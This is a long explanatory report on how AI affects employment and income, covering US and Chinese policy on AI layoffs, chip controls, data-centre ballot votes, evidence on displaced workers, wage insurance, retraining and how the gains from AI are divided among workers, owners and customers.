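American legislators have proposed measures that vary widely in strength. In November 2025, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Mark Warner, a Democrat, introduced a bill that would require large companies to report layoffs caused by AI. These reports would provide better data than the voluntary announcements that Challenger counts, but the bill would not restrict the layoffs.

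Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar went much further in September 2026 with the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which has not become law. It would ban superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a federal AI department. *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI*, published in the magazine Reason (2026), argues that the ban would reach systems already in use. The bill is based on the view that a country doesn't have to keep developing advanced AI because others might, so the risk that rivals will continue is a more serious objection to it than to a rule about notice or severance pay.

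The competition argument would be more convincing if countries with stricter dismissal rules adopted AI more slowly and then lost export sales to other countries, after allowing for differences in income and industry. China is a useful case because it is the rival that American politicians usually have in mind.

### How China treats workers replaced by AI

China's "AI Plus" programme, set out in the State Council's *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative*, encourages faster AI adoption in almost every industry between 2025 and 2035. One target is for new AI devices and agents to reach more than 90% of their potential use by 2030. By the end of 2025, more than 30% of manufacturers with annual revenue of at least 20 million yuan had adopted AI, according to Xinhua's *China issues guidelines to promote employment amid AI advances* (2026).

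Chinese courts and arbitrators have nevertheless ruled against several employers that replaced workers with AI. The Hangzhou government's *Chinese court defends labor rights in new AI-replacement case* (2026) describes the case of a quality supervisor named Zhou, who checked the output of AI models at a technology company for 25,000 yuan a month. When AI took over the checking, the company offered Zhou a lower position at 15,000 yuan. Zhou refused, and the company ended the contract.

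China's Labour Contract Law allows an employer to end a contract if a major change in objective circumstances makes it impossible to perform. The Hangzhou Intermediate People's Court decided that a company's use of AI was not such a change, unlike a merger or a relocation. It also found that the company's offer of other work at 40% less pay was not reasonable. Arbitrators in Beijing had reached a similar decision about a map data collector, reasoning that the employer chose to adopt AI and could not pass the risk on to its employee. Sixth Tone's *AI Took His Job. A Chinese Court Awarded Him $38,000* also describes a 2024 case in Guangzhou, in which a court ruled for a graphic designer replaced by AI tools.

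The rulings make replacing workers more expensive, but they don't prevent it. Zhou received more than 260,000 yuan. The company had earlier offered 311,695 yuan, and if it paid both amounts, the total was about 23 months of Zhou's salary. A company that saved the whole salary would recover that total in under two years, so it might still replace the next worker.

Many dismissed workers also never bring a case. ChinaTalk's *China on AI Job Loss* cites Chinese internet users who say that arbitration is tedious and that people fear a record of it will harm their job prospects. They also say the worst outcome for an employer is having to pay the severance it already owed. *Workers in China worry over being replaced* (Chan and Fu, 2026) describes a Beijing programmer whose boss asked whether AI could soon replace people in coding jobs. Two weeks later, the company laid off the programmer and about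 160 colleagues.

The rulings cover people who already have contracts. A company that hires fewer graduates, as many American companies seem to have done, breaks no rule about dismissal. Higher dismissal costs could even make employers more reluctant to hire beginners.

The State Council has since set out a broader employment plan for 2026 to 2030, which gives priority to stable employment in labour-intensive industries, Huang reports in *China unveils ‘employment-first’ plan that includes developing new AI-related jobs*. In the October 2026 document, the State Council says officials should promote AI first where labour is scarce or conditions are dangerous, and manage its scope and pace carefully in labour-intensive industries.

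The State Council document also encourages companies to try an "unemployment buffer period", in which they give affected workers advance notice and help them move to other jobs. But it sets no length for this period and no penalty for companies that ignore it. Officials reviewing some AI projects that could eliminate many jobs must assess the employment risk at the same time.

Chinese officials present softening AI's effect on jobs as compatible with keeping up in AI. *应对人工智能就业冲击务必要“早一步”* (2026), a commentary in Beijing's official newspaper, 北京日报, argues for preparing workers earlier rather than slowing the use of AI.

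China's policy therefore contradicts, at least on paper, the premise that China offers workers no protection. It is weaker evidence that protecting workers doesn't slow AI adoption, because the rulings are recent and nobody has shown how they affect it.

### American rules on layoffs and AI

American employers can usually dismiss a worker because AI is cheaper, without paying compensation, unless a contract or union agreement prevents it. The main federal rule, from 1988, requires employers with at least 100 full-time workers to give 60 days' notice of plant closures and mass layoffs, whatever the cause. A company that dismisses ten people from a large office, or stops hiring, usually does not have to give notice.

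States can add their own rules. New York requires 90 days' notice of mass layoffs, on a form that includes a checkbox for automation. An Illinois law that took effect in January 2026 bars employers from using AI in ways that discriminate and requires them to tell workers when they use it in decisions such as hiring and dismissal. The law covers AI that helps manage workers but does not stop employers from replacing workers with AI.

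In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to create a task force that would challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, but the threat of a lawsuit may discourage states from passing new ones. In July 2025 the Senate had voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill.

### What chip export controls change

Since 2022 the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China, mainly for security reasons. American sellers bear part of the cost. When the government required a licence to sell Nvidia's H20 chip to China in April 2025, Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for inventory and purchase commitments it could no longer use.

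Chinese laboratories responded partly by renting Nvidia chips in other countries, which moved some of the work of building and running data centres there. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to stop these rentals. Companies now need a licence for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* by the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026). Data centres outside China could lose customers, while Chinese chipmakers could gain them.

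According to unnamed sources cited in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026), the Chinese laboratory Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses all access to these chips. Moonshot publishes open-weight models, which help limit what American companies pay for AI. The controls could therefore raise AI costs for some American businesses as well as Chinese ones.

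The effect on employment is less clear. More expensive computing makes it less profitable to replace workers in China, but it also makes Chinese companies that depend on AI less competitive. So far there is evidence on chip sales and model releases, but little on how many jobs have moved or disappeared.

### Local votes against data centres

On 3 November 2026, Americans in 10 states voted on 41 local measures to restrict data centres, according to a CNBC count cited in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). The industry lost 40 of the votes (Stanciuc, 2026, *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes*) and won only in Harwood, North Dakota (Mahoney, 2026, *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*). Overall, 77% of voters opposed the projects, and citizens rather than elected officials started more than half of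 the measures.

The votes are weak evidence of what people think about AI taking office jobs, because voters' reasons included utility bills, pollution, water use and local control. In Texas, a community organiser told Ruddock that rural people resented politicians who said there was no money for schools while giving billions to data centres.

A measure usually reaches the ballot where opposition is already strong, so the places that voted were not a random sample of the country. Building trades unions have often supported data centres because their members get the construction work.

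A town that bans data centres protects its residents from noise and water use, but the developer can build in another county on the same electricity grid. The town then loses the construction jobs and tax revenue, and its residents may still pay more for power. The ban also does not protect a local accountant's job, because an AI system can do the work from a data centre anywhere.

Statewide limits would have larger effects. Ruddock reports that the incoming governors of Georgia and Maine have called for a pause in data-centre construction. In Texas, Governor-elect Gina Hinojosa has called for a moratorium until the legislature can pass restrictions, and Senator-elect James Talarico wants to end the state's tax exemption. If enough states did the same, computing would become scarcer and more expensive. That could slow displacement, but it would also raise costs for small firms that use AI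 and favour the AI companies that already have data centres.

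## Which workers bear the costs, and what has helped displaced workers

Some office workers may lose their jobs to AI. Others may never get a first job, earn less for the same work, or see a skill they spent years learning lose its value. These losses affect different people, and a policy that helps with one may do nothing for another.

### Four kinds of loss

Layoffs are the most visible loss, but the job cuts that US employers attribute to AI equal less than 1% of monthly layoffs. Customer support agents and office clerks are at high risk because AI can do many of their main tasks.

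Reduced hiring mostly hurts people looking for a first job, which accounts for the age gap in the US payroll records. They miss out on experience as well as pay, and they usually can't claim unemployment benefits.

The clearest evidence of lower earnings for the same kind of work is for freelancers, whose clients can offer less for each new contract. Employees' base salaries have barely changed. But more people may be moving from employment into freelance work. In testimony to a US Senate committee, the economist Liya Palagashvili reported that solo self-employment has risen disproportionately in AI-exposed occupations since early 2024. The figures don't show that AI caused the rise, and some people prefer to work for themselves. However, a bookkeeper who becomes a contractor usually gives up paid leave and unemployment insurance, even at the same hourly rate.

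Experienced workers have the most to lose when a skill falls in value, which can happen even in a growing occupation. Papanikolaou (2025), in *Discussion of “AI Exposure and the Adaptive Capacity of Workers”*, describes a study of American workers' earnings between 1980 and 2010. Technologies that helped people with non-routine work increased demand for their occupations. Yet earnings fell modestly for people already in those occupations, while new entrants earned more. Older workers and those with relatively high pay lost the most, probably because the new technology made their skills less useful.

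The record number of software developers doesn't prove that experienced developers are doing well. In the payroll data so far, though, generative AI has mostly been associated with fewer jobs for beginners and more for their older colleagues.

### What happens after people lose a job

The best-known study of displaced workers, by Louis Jacobson, Robert LaLonde and Daniel Sullivan, appeared in 1993. They followed workers in Pennsylvania who had spent at least six years with an employer and then left during mass layoffs in the 1980s. Years later, these workers still earned about 25% less than they would have if they had kept their jobs. Pennsylvania's heavy industry was in decline at the time, so office workers in a stronger economy may lose less.

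Goldman Sachs economists have studied workers who lost jobs to technology. According to the news outlet KTVZ, they identified occupations that new technologies had disrupted since 1980 and used long-running government surveys to follow people who had worked in them. Fortune (2026) reports that these workers took about a month longer to find work than other displaced workers, and that their real earnings losses were more than 3% larger once they found it. Many moved into more routine jobs that needed fewer analytical and social skills. Those displaced between the ages of 25 and 35 also built up less wealth, largely because they bought homes later.

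In October 2026 Goldman published a first analysis of people who had lost AI-exposed jobs since 2025. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar*, reports that these people took about a month longer to find work than other displaced workers and were about 10 percentage points more likely to be unemployed a year later. The extra time was about five weeks for people aged 35 and over and three weeks for younger people, who also went through fewer temporary jobs. Older workers may move into jobs that are also exposed to AI and could then be displaced again.

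Goldman classified people by the job they lost, regardless of why they lost it, so the group includes people who lost their jobs only because their employers were short of money. The one-year figure is also less certain than it looks, because the government survey behind it recorded who was working in January 2026, when few of the people who lost a job in 2025 had been out of it for a full year.

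The same survey suggests that job loss has become more costly for workers in general. Among people who lost a full-time job between 2023 and 2025 after holding it for at least three years, and who then found another, about 49% earned at least as much as before, down from 62% in the previous survey. Since these figures cover all occupations, a weak job market is a more likely explanation for the drop than AI. By January 2026, 73% of displaced long-tenure workers aged 25 to 54 were working again, compared with 57% of those aged 55 to 64.

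Goldman economist Pierfrancesco Mei finds it encouraging that younger workers recover more quickly. But the survey covers only people who have had a job, so it can't show how graduates who never got one are doing.

### Which workers could find another job

Sam Manning and Tomás Aguirre have tried to measure how well workers in each occupation would cope with losing their job. Manning and Aguirre (2026), in *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?*, call this adaptive capacity and calculate it from four things:

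- **Savings:** the typical worker's wealth, leaving out homes, vehicles and businesses and subtracting unsecured debt. People with savings can search longer before they have to accept a poor offer.
- **Age:** the share of workers aged 55 or over, which lowers the score.
- **Local job market:** how many jobs there are per square mile in the places where people in the occupation work.
- **Transferable skills:** how closely the occupation's skills and activities match those of other jobs, with more weight for large and growing occupations.

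For example, suppose an economy has two occupations besides secretary, with 100 jobs each. One is 90% similar to a secretary's job, but the government expects it to shrink by 10%. The other is 50% similar and likely to grow by 10%. The secretary's transferability is then (90 × 0.9 + 110 × 0.5) / 200, or 0.68.

For each of the four measures, Manning and Aguirre calculate how many standard deviations an occupation's value is from the average worker's. They average the four results and convert the average into a percentile. A score of 14 means that workers in the occupation are, on average, better placed than only 14% of the workforce.

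The table combines these scores with the exposure ratings by Eloundou and colleagues.

| Occupation | Exposure | Adaptive capacity | Workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web and digital interface designers | 68% | 100 | 111,000 |
| Financial and investment analysts | 50% | 99 | 341,000 |
| Information security analysts | 54% | 97 | 179,000 |
| Receptionists and information clerks | 58% | 30 | 965,000 |
| Medical secretaries and assistants | 62% | 23 | 831,000 |
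| General office clerks | 50% | 22 | 2.5 million |
| Other secretaries and assistants, except legal and executive | 59% | 14 | 1.7 million |

Of the 37.1 million people in the most exposed quarter of the workforce, about 26.5 million work in occupations with above-average adaptive capacity, mainly professional, technical and managerial ones. Another 6.1 million, or 4.2% of the workforce, work in occupations in the lowest quarter for adaptive capacity. According to *Measuring US workers’ capacity to adapt to AI-driven job displacement* (Manning, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026), 86% of these 6.1 million are women.

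The size of this vulnerable group is uncertain. Office clerks, secretaries and medical secretaries make up about 5 million of it, and office clerks and medical secretaries are just below the cut-off of 25, so a small change in the data or method could remove more than half of the group. Manning and Aguirre put the number at 3.3 million in a book version that covers 300 occupations instead of 356. In both versions, the group consists mainly of clerical and administrative workers.

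Vulnerable workers are spread fairly evenly across the United States, making up between 3.1% and 5.2% of workers in nine out of ten urban areas. The share is highest in college towns and state capitals, such as Laramie in Wyoming and Springfield in Illinois, where universities and government offices employ many clerks. In San Jose, in Silicon Valley, the share is 2.9%. AI is therefore less likely than factory closures to devastate a few towns, but help aimed at particular regions would miss most of the people who need it.

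Papanikolaou points out that the index omits housing, the main form of saving for many families, and gives all four factors equal weight without evidence that they matter equally. Younger workers may also have more to lose than the index suggests, because they have more years of earnings ahead.

Professionals' high scores also call for caution, because studies disagree about whether better-educated workers lose less of their earnings when displaced. One study that Manning and Aguirre cite found that displaced workers with a bachelor's degree lost 20% of their earnings, while high school dropouts lost only 3%, because graduates lost more training specific to their old employer. A Swedish study found smaller losses among better-educated workers.

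The index also relies on evidence from times when one employer or industry was in trouble while others were hiring. A financial analyst's skills transfer well to accounting and management consulting, but that would help much less if AI reduced hiring in all three. Savings would still help the analyst get through a long job search.

### Software services in India and call centres in the Philippines

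Companies in rich countries can also cut office work abroad, often by renewing a contract with an outsourcing firm for less work. The people who then lose their jobs don't appear in the company's headcount or in its home country's unemployment figures.

India's largest software services company, Tata Consultancy Services, announced in July 2025 that it would cut about 12,000 jobs, mostly in middle and senior grades. Its headcount fell from 613,069 to 593,314 in the three months to September. The chief executive, K. Krithivasan, denied that productivity gains from AI were the reason and blamed a skills mismatch. Infosys, a rival that sells similar services, added about 8,000 employees in the same quarter, so the cuts did not reflect a collapse in demand for Indian programmers. If AI had made much of the two companies' work unnecessary by then, both would probably have been shrinking.

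Outsourcing companies may be more vulnerable to AI than the multinational firms in Raymond and Dillon's study, which employ programmers in India directly. Many outsourcing companies charge clients by the number of people on a project, so they lose revenue when the same work takes fewer people.

In the Philippines, call centres and other outsourced office services employed about 1.8 million people at the end of 2024, up from about 1.7 million a year earlier, according to the industry's association. The industry provided about 4% of the country's jobs, but its revenue of $38 billion equalled about 8% of GDP. A fall in demand for these services would therefore also hurt many people outside the industry, such as shopkeepers and landlords.

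Most of the agents in the customer support experiment by Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond worked in the Philippines. Productivity gains like theirs could let Philippine call centres win business from more expensive countries. But systems like Klarna's answer customers without a human agent, and low wages give Philippine call centres a much smaller advantage over software than over American workers.

Philippine law is stricter than American law in one respect. An employer that replaces workers with labour-saving devices must give a month's notice and pay at least one month's salary for each year of service. An agent who has worked for three years would get at least three months' pay. The state unemployment benefit adds at most two months at half of the insured salary, so someone whose search takes much longer has to rely on savings or family. The law doesn't cover people whom call centres never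 hire.

### Wage insurance

Wage insurance pays displaced workers part of the difference if their new job pays less than their old one. The United States offered it under Trade Adjustment Assistance, a programme for people who lost jobs because of international trade. Someone aged 50 or over who went from a $50,000 job to a $40,000 job could receive half the difference, or $5,000 a year, for two years.

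*Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers* (Hyman, Kovak and Leive, 2024) used the age limit to estimate the effect of wage insurance on 76,500 workers at about 1,000 firms. People who lose their jobs at 49 and at 50 should be much alike, but only the older ones qualified. Other benefits also become easier to get at 50, especially disability insurance, which can discourage people from working. To account for this, the researchers subtracted the difference they found at age 50 among workers whom the government had turned down for the programme.

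Eligibility for wage insurance raised the chance of having a job by 8 to 17 percentage points during the first two years. Eligible workers initially spent about three months less out of work. Over four years they earned $18,000 more, not counting the insurance payments, which is 26% above the $68,630 that similar workers without wage insurance averaged. NBER's *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers* (2024) shows that the gain was only around $10,000 before the adjustment for other benefits. The $18,000 estimate therefore depends on the rejected applicants being a fair comparison.

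The gain came from finding work sooner. Hyman, Kovak and Leive found no sign that eligible workers settled for lower wages, and their employment advantage disappeared after four years. Wage insurance also did not lead more of them to change industry, although its supporters had hoped it would. Extra tax revenue and lower unemployment payments more than covered the cost to the government.

This last result might not hold if every displaced worker had wage insurance. If 100 people are competing for 80 jobs, a programme that makes ten of them search harder mostly changes who gets the jobs.

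The younger workers in the comparison group also had access to help. They could receive longer unemployment benefits if they took part in training, which may have kept some of them out of work. The researchers' model of job search suggests that these generous benefits don't explain the result. But *Wage Insurance and Labor Market Trajectories* (Hyman, Kovak and colleagues, 2021), an earlier study using data from Virginia, found that wage insurance and training may have similar effects in the long run.

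Wage insurance has done less well elsewhere, perhaps because of its rules. In a randomised trial, Canada offered workers 75% of the difference between their old and new wages if they found a full-time job within 26 weeks. Many couldn't, and the effects were modest. In Germany, workers had to apply before starting a new job, and few took part.

The American results should apply reasonably well to older clerks and support agents, because the workers studied included people in services and the effects did not differ by sex or education. Better-paid professionals would need different rules, because recent versions of the programme capped total payments at $10,000 and excluded people who earned more than $50,000 in their new job. A programmer whose salary fell from $130,000 to $90,000 would have received nothing. Wage insurance would not help graduates looking for a first job, because they have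 no previous wage to insure.

A version for AI would also need rules for who qualifies. Equitable Growth's *Lessons from past trade adjustment policies to support displaced workers* (2026) says Trade Adjustment Assistance failed to reach many of the workers it was meant to help. Applicants had to show that they had lost their jobs because of trade. Showing that AI caused a job loss could be even harder, because employers and their staff disagree about the reasons for layoffs. Covering all displaced workers would avoid this problem but cost more at the start.

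The programme stopped accepting new groups of workers in July 2022. In March 2026, Democrats in the House of Representatives introduced a bill to revive it, but it had not left committee by September, according to LegiScan's *Trade Adjustment Assistance Modernization Act* (2026).

### Retraining

*How Retrainable Are AI-Exposed Workers?* (Hyman, Lahey and colleagues, 2025) compares people who trained under the main US workforce programme from 2012 to 2023, over about 108,000 periods of training, with similar people who received only job-search help. The trainees are similar to the group with low adaptive capacity. Harvard (2025) reports that their most common AI-exposed occupations were customer service representative, cashier and office clerk.

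After training, trainees from AI-exposed occupations earned about $1,470 a quarter more than the comparison group (nearly $5,900 a year), or about 15% of what the average participant had earned before. Those who trained for other jobs with high AI exposure gained about $1,040 a quarter, 29% less than those who chose more general training. An office clerk may therefore do better to train in nursing than in data analysis.

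These gains are probably overstated. The study included only people who had earnings in all three quarters before and after the programme, so it can't show whether training helps people find work. It also followed earnings for only three quarters afterwards. Caseworkers decided who could enrol and may have chosen people who were likely to do well anyway.

More rigorous studies have found mixed results. In a randomised evaluation of the programme's predecessor, the research firm Mathematica found that access to training funds did not raise earnings within 30 months. Hyman (2018), in *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?*, found a better result for Trade Adjustment Assistance, which combined training with longer unemployment benefits. Applications went to government investigators more or less at random, and some investigators approved more than others. Hyman compared their cases and found that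 approved workers earned about $50,000 more over ten years, although the yearly gain had disappeared by the end.

Training may have become more useful since the pandemic. Hyman, Lahey and colleagues extended the study of AI-exposed workers to 2024 and found that the gain from training rose from about $1,000 a quarter before 2020 to $3,000 in 2022–2024, mainly because more trainees moved into less exposed jobs. Employers were short of staff for much of the later period, so trainees might gain less when hiring is slow.

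*Did US Worker Retraining Reduce Participant Automation Exposure?* (2026), a study on Google DeepMind's website, reached a different conclusion about the jobs people moved into. It examined more than 23 million records from the same programme and found that the programme rarely moved people into work less exposed to automation. Many returned to their old field. Participants might also have made some of the wage gains without the programme, as they recovered from an unusually bad period.

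The two studies measure different things. The DeepMind study used the share of routine tasks in a job rather than the job's exposure to AI. It also has so many records that it probably includes many people who received no training. Perhaps the minority who trained for and moved into less exposed jobs did well, while most participants never made such a move.

Retraining seems a reasonable option for clerks who can move into growing occupations such as nursing, but there is little evidence on whether it helps professionals. A clerk who earned $40,000 can match that income after a short course more easily than a programmer who earned $130,000 can match theirs. Older workers also have fewer years to recover the cost of retraining, which is one reason the United States offered wage insurance to people over 50.

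American legislators still favour training. GovAI's *How Congress Is Approaching AI’s Labor Market Impacts* counts six bills on AI and employment introduced in the year to March 2026. The bills focus mainly on training and better data.

### Helping people get a first job

Wage insurance and most retraining for displaced workers do little to help graduates who have not yet found a first job. The alternatives are to make beginners cheaper to employ or to give them experience before they apply for jobs.

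Sweden tried the first approach between 2007 and 2009, when it cut the payroll tax that employers paid for workers aged 26 and under from about 31% of wages to 15%. This reduced the cost of employing a young worker by about 12%. Emmanuel Saez, Benjamin Schoefer and David Seim compared these workers with slightly older ones whose tax had not changed, and found that youth employment rose by 2 to 3 percentage points. Young people's take-home pay did not rise relative to that of older colleagues, so employers kept much of the saving, including on people they would have employed anyway.

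The American charity Year Up takes the second approach. It gives young adults on low incomes six months of classes and then a six-month internship, often in IT support or finance. In a randomised trial of 2,544 applicants, those offered a place earned 53% more than the others about a year and a half later, and large gains lasted for years. The programme cost about $28,000 per person, of which employers paid more than half.

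Year Up's trial covered the kind of work that many beginners now struggle to get, but the participants started in 2013 and 2014. An internship in IT support leads to a job only if the company still needs junior support staff afterwards. The programme might have to prepare people for other work, such as supervising the AI systems that answer routine requests.

A subsidy on the Swedish scale may also be too small where AI does a beginner's work cheaply. Suppose a junior analyst costs a company $60,000 a year, and AI plus some of a senior analyst's time can do the same work for $45,000. A 12% subsidy lowers the junior's cost to about $53,000, so the company still saves money by not hiring one. A 25% subsidy would make the costs equal. A smaller one could be enough if the company expected to keep the analyst and benefit from the training.

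## How the gains are divided among workers, owners and customers

Training and wage insurance help workers who have lost a job, but everyone else's income depends on who keeps the money that AI saves. Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, argues that competition is essential for sharing the gains widely but not enough by itself (Barr, 2026, *Will Artificial Intelligence Broadly Raise Living Standards*).

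### Dividing a saving of $100

Suppose AI lets a company complete a piece of work with $100 less labour. The company pays the AI supplier out of that saving, and the rest goes to its customers, remaining staff and owners.

In a standard model of competition, n identical companies that all make the same saving pass on n/(n+1) of it to customers. One company passes on half, and nine pass on 90%. The table assumes that the remaining staff can bargain for a third of any profit left.

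| Who gets the $100 | Nine sellers, cheap AI | One seller, expensive AI |
|---|---|---|
| AI supplier | $10 | $40 |
| Customers, through lower prices | $81 | $30 |
| Remaining staff | $3 | $10 |
| Owners | $6 | $20 |

The staff gain more from the single seller because competition among nine sellers leaves little profit to bargain over. If the staff had no bargaining power, the owners would get $9 with nine sellers or $30 with one. If the single seller could buy AI for $10 instead of $40, its customers would save $45 and its owners would gain $30.

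In both cases, the workers the company no longer needs lose $100 in wages. Lower prices help them as customers, but they need other work to replace the income.

Evidence from before generative AI suggests these proportions are plausible. Sharat Ganapati, Joseph Shapiro and Reed Walker found that American manufacturers passed on about 70% of changes in their energy costs to customers. Patrick Kline and co-authors compared companies that won valuable patents with similar companies whose applications initially failed. Workers received about 30 cents of each extra dollar the patents earned, but starting pay did not rise.

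AI makes a program cheaper to write, but a vendor's price depends more on competition and the cost of serving one more user than on the cost of writing the program. A vendor without close rivals could therefore keep most of the saving until a cheaper product appears.

### Pay in exposed jobs

In the ADP payroll records, pay has changed much less than hiring. The clearest earnings losses are among freelancers and new graduates. The 2025 version of the Danish chatbot study estimated that workers received only 3 to 7% of their productivity gains as higher earnings.

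Average pay can be misleading when companies hire fewer beginners. If a team has two juniors on $60,000 and eight seniors on $120,000, its average salary is $108,000. If the juniors leave and the company doesn't replace them, the average rises by 11% although nobody has had a raise.

AI could narrow pay gaps within an occupation, because beginners and weaker performers often improve most when they use it. But the experiments that found this measured speed and quality, not pay. A support agent who resolves more requests earns more only if the employer pays for results or another employer offers a better wage.

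Gaps between occupations could widen. Barr cites a Federal Reserve survey in which 43% of workers with a graduate degree had used AI in the previous month, compared with 10% of those with a high school education or less. Better-educated workers will therefore gain more if AI mostly helps its users, and lose more if it mostly replaces them.

### The labour share and corporate profits

American workers received 52.8% of the income produced by non-farm businesses in the second quarter of 2026, the lowest share since records began in 1947, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*. Barr, cited in EconoTimes' *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (2026), says the share stayed between 60% and 65% after the Second World War, began falling in 2001 and fell especially steeply over the past year. Changes in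 how statisticians divide income between labour and capital explain only part of the fall.

A broader measure, employees' pay and benefits as a share of national income, covers the whole economy but leaves out the earnings of the self-employed. International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026) reports that it was 49.6% in the third quarter. The full-year figure is likely to be below half for the first time since records began in 1929.

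Workers' share can fall even when their pay doesn't, if profits grow faster. But in the year to the second quarter, hourly pay and benefits also fell by 0.1% after inflation, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026).

In the same release, businesses' labour cost per unit of output rose by 1.4% over the year, while their prices rose by 4.7%. The labour share equals labour cost per unit divided by price, so these changes lowered it by about 3%, or 1.7 percentage points. Productivity grew by 2.1%, close to its long-run average. If AI had caused the fall by letting companies produce much more with the same staff, productivity should have grown unusually fast.

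US productivity rose at an annual rate of 3.6% in the third quarter of 2026 (Newsroom America, *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026*, 2026), but quarterly figures swing widely. Gregory Daco, chief economist of the consultancy EY-Parthenon, argued in September that the productivity gains up to then predated AI (Roytburg, *Workers’ share of America’s income is at a record low*, 2026).

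Workers report that AI saves them 2.2% of their hours, which gives a rough upper limit on its direct effect on the labour share. If employers had cut their wage bills by that much and kept all the money, the labour share would be about 1.2 percentage points lower. It has fallen by at least seven points since 2001. The true effect is probably much smaller than the limit, because there has been no widespread job loss and many workers spend the saved time on other tasks.

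US corporate profits reached an annual rate of $4.42 trillion in the third quarter, up 23% from a year earlier, while the economy grew by 6% before adjusting for inflation, according to EconoTimes' *Corporate Earnings Rise to 13.37% of U.S. GDP* (2026). Much of the rise in profits since 2019 has little to do with AI. Baker's *Surprise! Profit Share Hits Another Record High* (2026) reports that profits rose by 303% in computers and electronics between 2019 and mid-2026, but also by 292% in chemicals, which includes drugs, and by 590% in fossil fuels.

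Sales of AI equipment account for more of the latest increase in corporate profits. Nvidia's gross profit grew by roughly $45 billion between the third quarters of its last two financial years. At an annual rate, that equals about a fifth of the total $830 billion increase, although gross profit does not subtract research and other overheads. Nvidia records its profit when it sells a chip, while the buyer spreads the cost over several years. The investment boom can therefore raise total profits before AI has saved its users any labour, and some of the increase could disappear if the boom ended.

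### Who owns the shares

American households' shares gained $10.31 trillion in 2025 and reached a record 33% of household wealth, according to Axios' *Stocks drive record share of American wealth* (2026). The richest 10% of households owned about 87% of them. The bottom half owned 1.1%, according to the Federal Reserve's *Share of Corporate Equities and Mutual Fund Shares* (2026).

The table divides the 2025 increase in proportion to ownership, assuming 134 million households.

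| Households by wealth | Share of stocks | Part of the increase | Average per household |
|---|---|---|---|
| Richest 10% | 87% | $9.0 trillion | $670,000 |
| Next 40% | 12% | $1.2 trillion | $23,000 |
| Bottom half | 1% | $0.1 trillion | $1,700 |

Stock ownership is also very unequal within the richest tenth. The richest 1% own more than half of all stock wealth, according to International Business Times' *Wall Street Is Trading Near Record Highs* (2026).

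Many Americans own a small amount of stock. A Gallup poll quoted by the radio station KBEW 98 Country found that 58% of American adults owned stock in April 2026, mostly through retirement accounts. Only 19% of families owned shares directly in 2025, and the typical holding among those families was $30,000 (Beren, 2026, *Fewer Families Own Stocks Directly, 19.0% in 2025*).

How much people gain depends on their age as well as their wealth. ABC News' *Americans 75 and older are wealthiest age group, Fed survey finds* (2026) reports that stock market gains helped make families headed by someone aged 75 or over the wealthiest in the country, while the youngest families' wealth fell over three years. Workers in their early twenties, who have fared worst in occupations exposed to AI, therefore have the least investment income to offset their losses.

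Households without shares benefit from higher profits only indirectly, for example when shareholders spend more or pay more tax. Otherwise, they gain from AI only through higher wages, lower prices or better products. They would lose little directly in a stock market crash, but could still lose their jobs in the recession that followed.

### What customers gain from free and cheap AI

National accounts record what people pay, so they miss most of the value of a free chatbot. To estimate that value, Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson asked Americans whether they would give up generative AI for a month in exchange for various sums of money. Users wanted an average of $98. Across 82 million users, that amounts to about $97 billion a year, compared with the roughly $7 billion that the leading AI companies earned from generative AI in America in 2024. Stanford's AI Index put the annual value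 to American consumers at $172 billion by early 2026.

These estimates are uncertain because people often demand more to give something up than they would pay to get it. The estimates also measure the value of having any generative AI at all. Someone who lost only ChatGPT could switch to Claude or Gemini and might want just a few dollars in compensation. Competition between similar services is one reason so much of the value goes to users.

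Customers also gain when other companies pass on their savings from AI as lower prices, but there is little direct evidence of how much they pass on. Prices across American business have been rising quickly, which would hide small reductions due to AI.

### Taxing capital or AI use

Daron Acemoglu, Andrea Manera and Pascual Restrepo argue that American taxes encourage too much automation. In 2020 they estimated that the effective tax rate was between 25.5% and 33.5% on labour but only about 5% on equipment and software. If an employee would do some work for $70 after tax and costs the employer $100, the employer would save money by switching to software that costs $85 before tax and $89 with tax. The switch would use $85 of resources to replace work the employee would do for $70. Higher taxes on capital and lower taxes on labour would remove the incentive to make it.

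The strongest objection to these taxes is that they would also discourage investment that creates jobs. Mark Curtis and co-authors found that when the United States cut taxes on manufacturers' equipment, the factories that benefited most invested more and employed more people, although average pay did not rise. That evidence predates generative AI, which may replace workers more directly than factory equipment did.

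Dario Amodei of Anthropic has suggested taxing AI companies' revenue at perhaps 3% and having the government redistribute the money. A 3% tax on Anthropic's and OpenAI's recent annualized revenue would raise about $4.5 billion a year, or $17 per American adult. The total would grow with AI revenue, but the tax would also make AI more expensive for people who use it to do their own jobs better. Companies could avoid it by running open-weight models on their own computers. No country has tried such a tax on a scale that would show its effect on jobs.

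### Public wealth funds and broader ownership

A public wealth fund owns investments on behalf of citizens and can pay them a dividend. In 2021 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, proposed that large American companies pay 2.5% of their market value into such a fund each year, in shares. A tax on private land would add to the fund.

The fund would have to be very large to provide a substantial income. If it owned a tenth of the shares that households held at the end of 2025, it would be worth about $6.8 trillion. Paying out 4% of that each year would give each adult about $1,000. Existing shareholders would bear the cost of building it up, and the government would have a financial interest in companies it is supposed to regulate.

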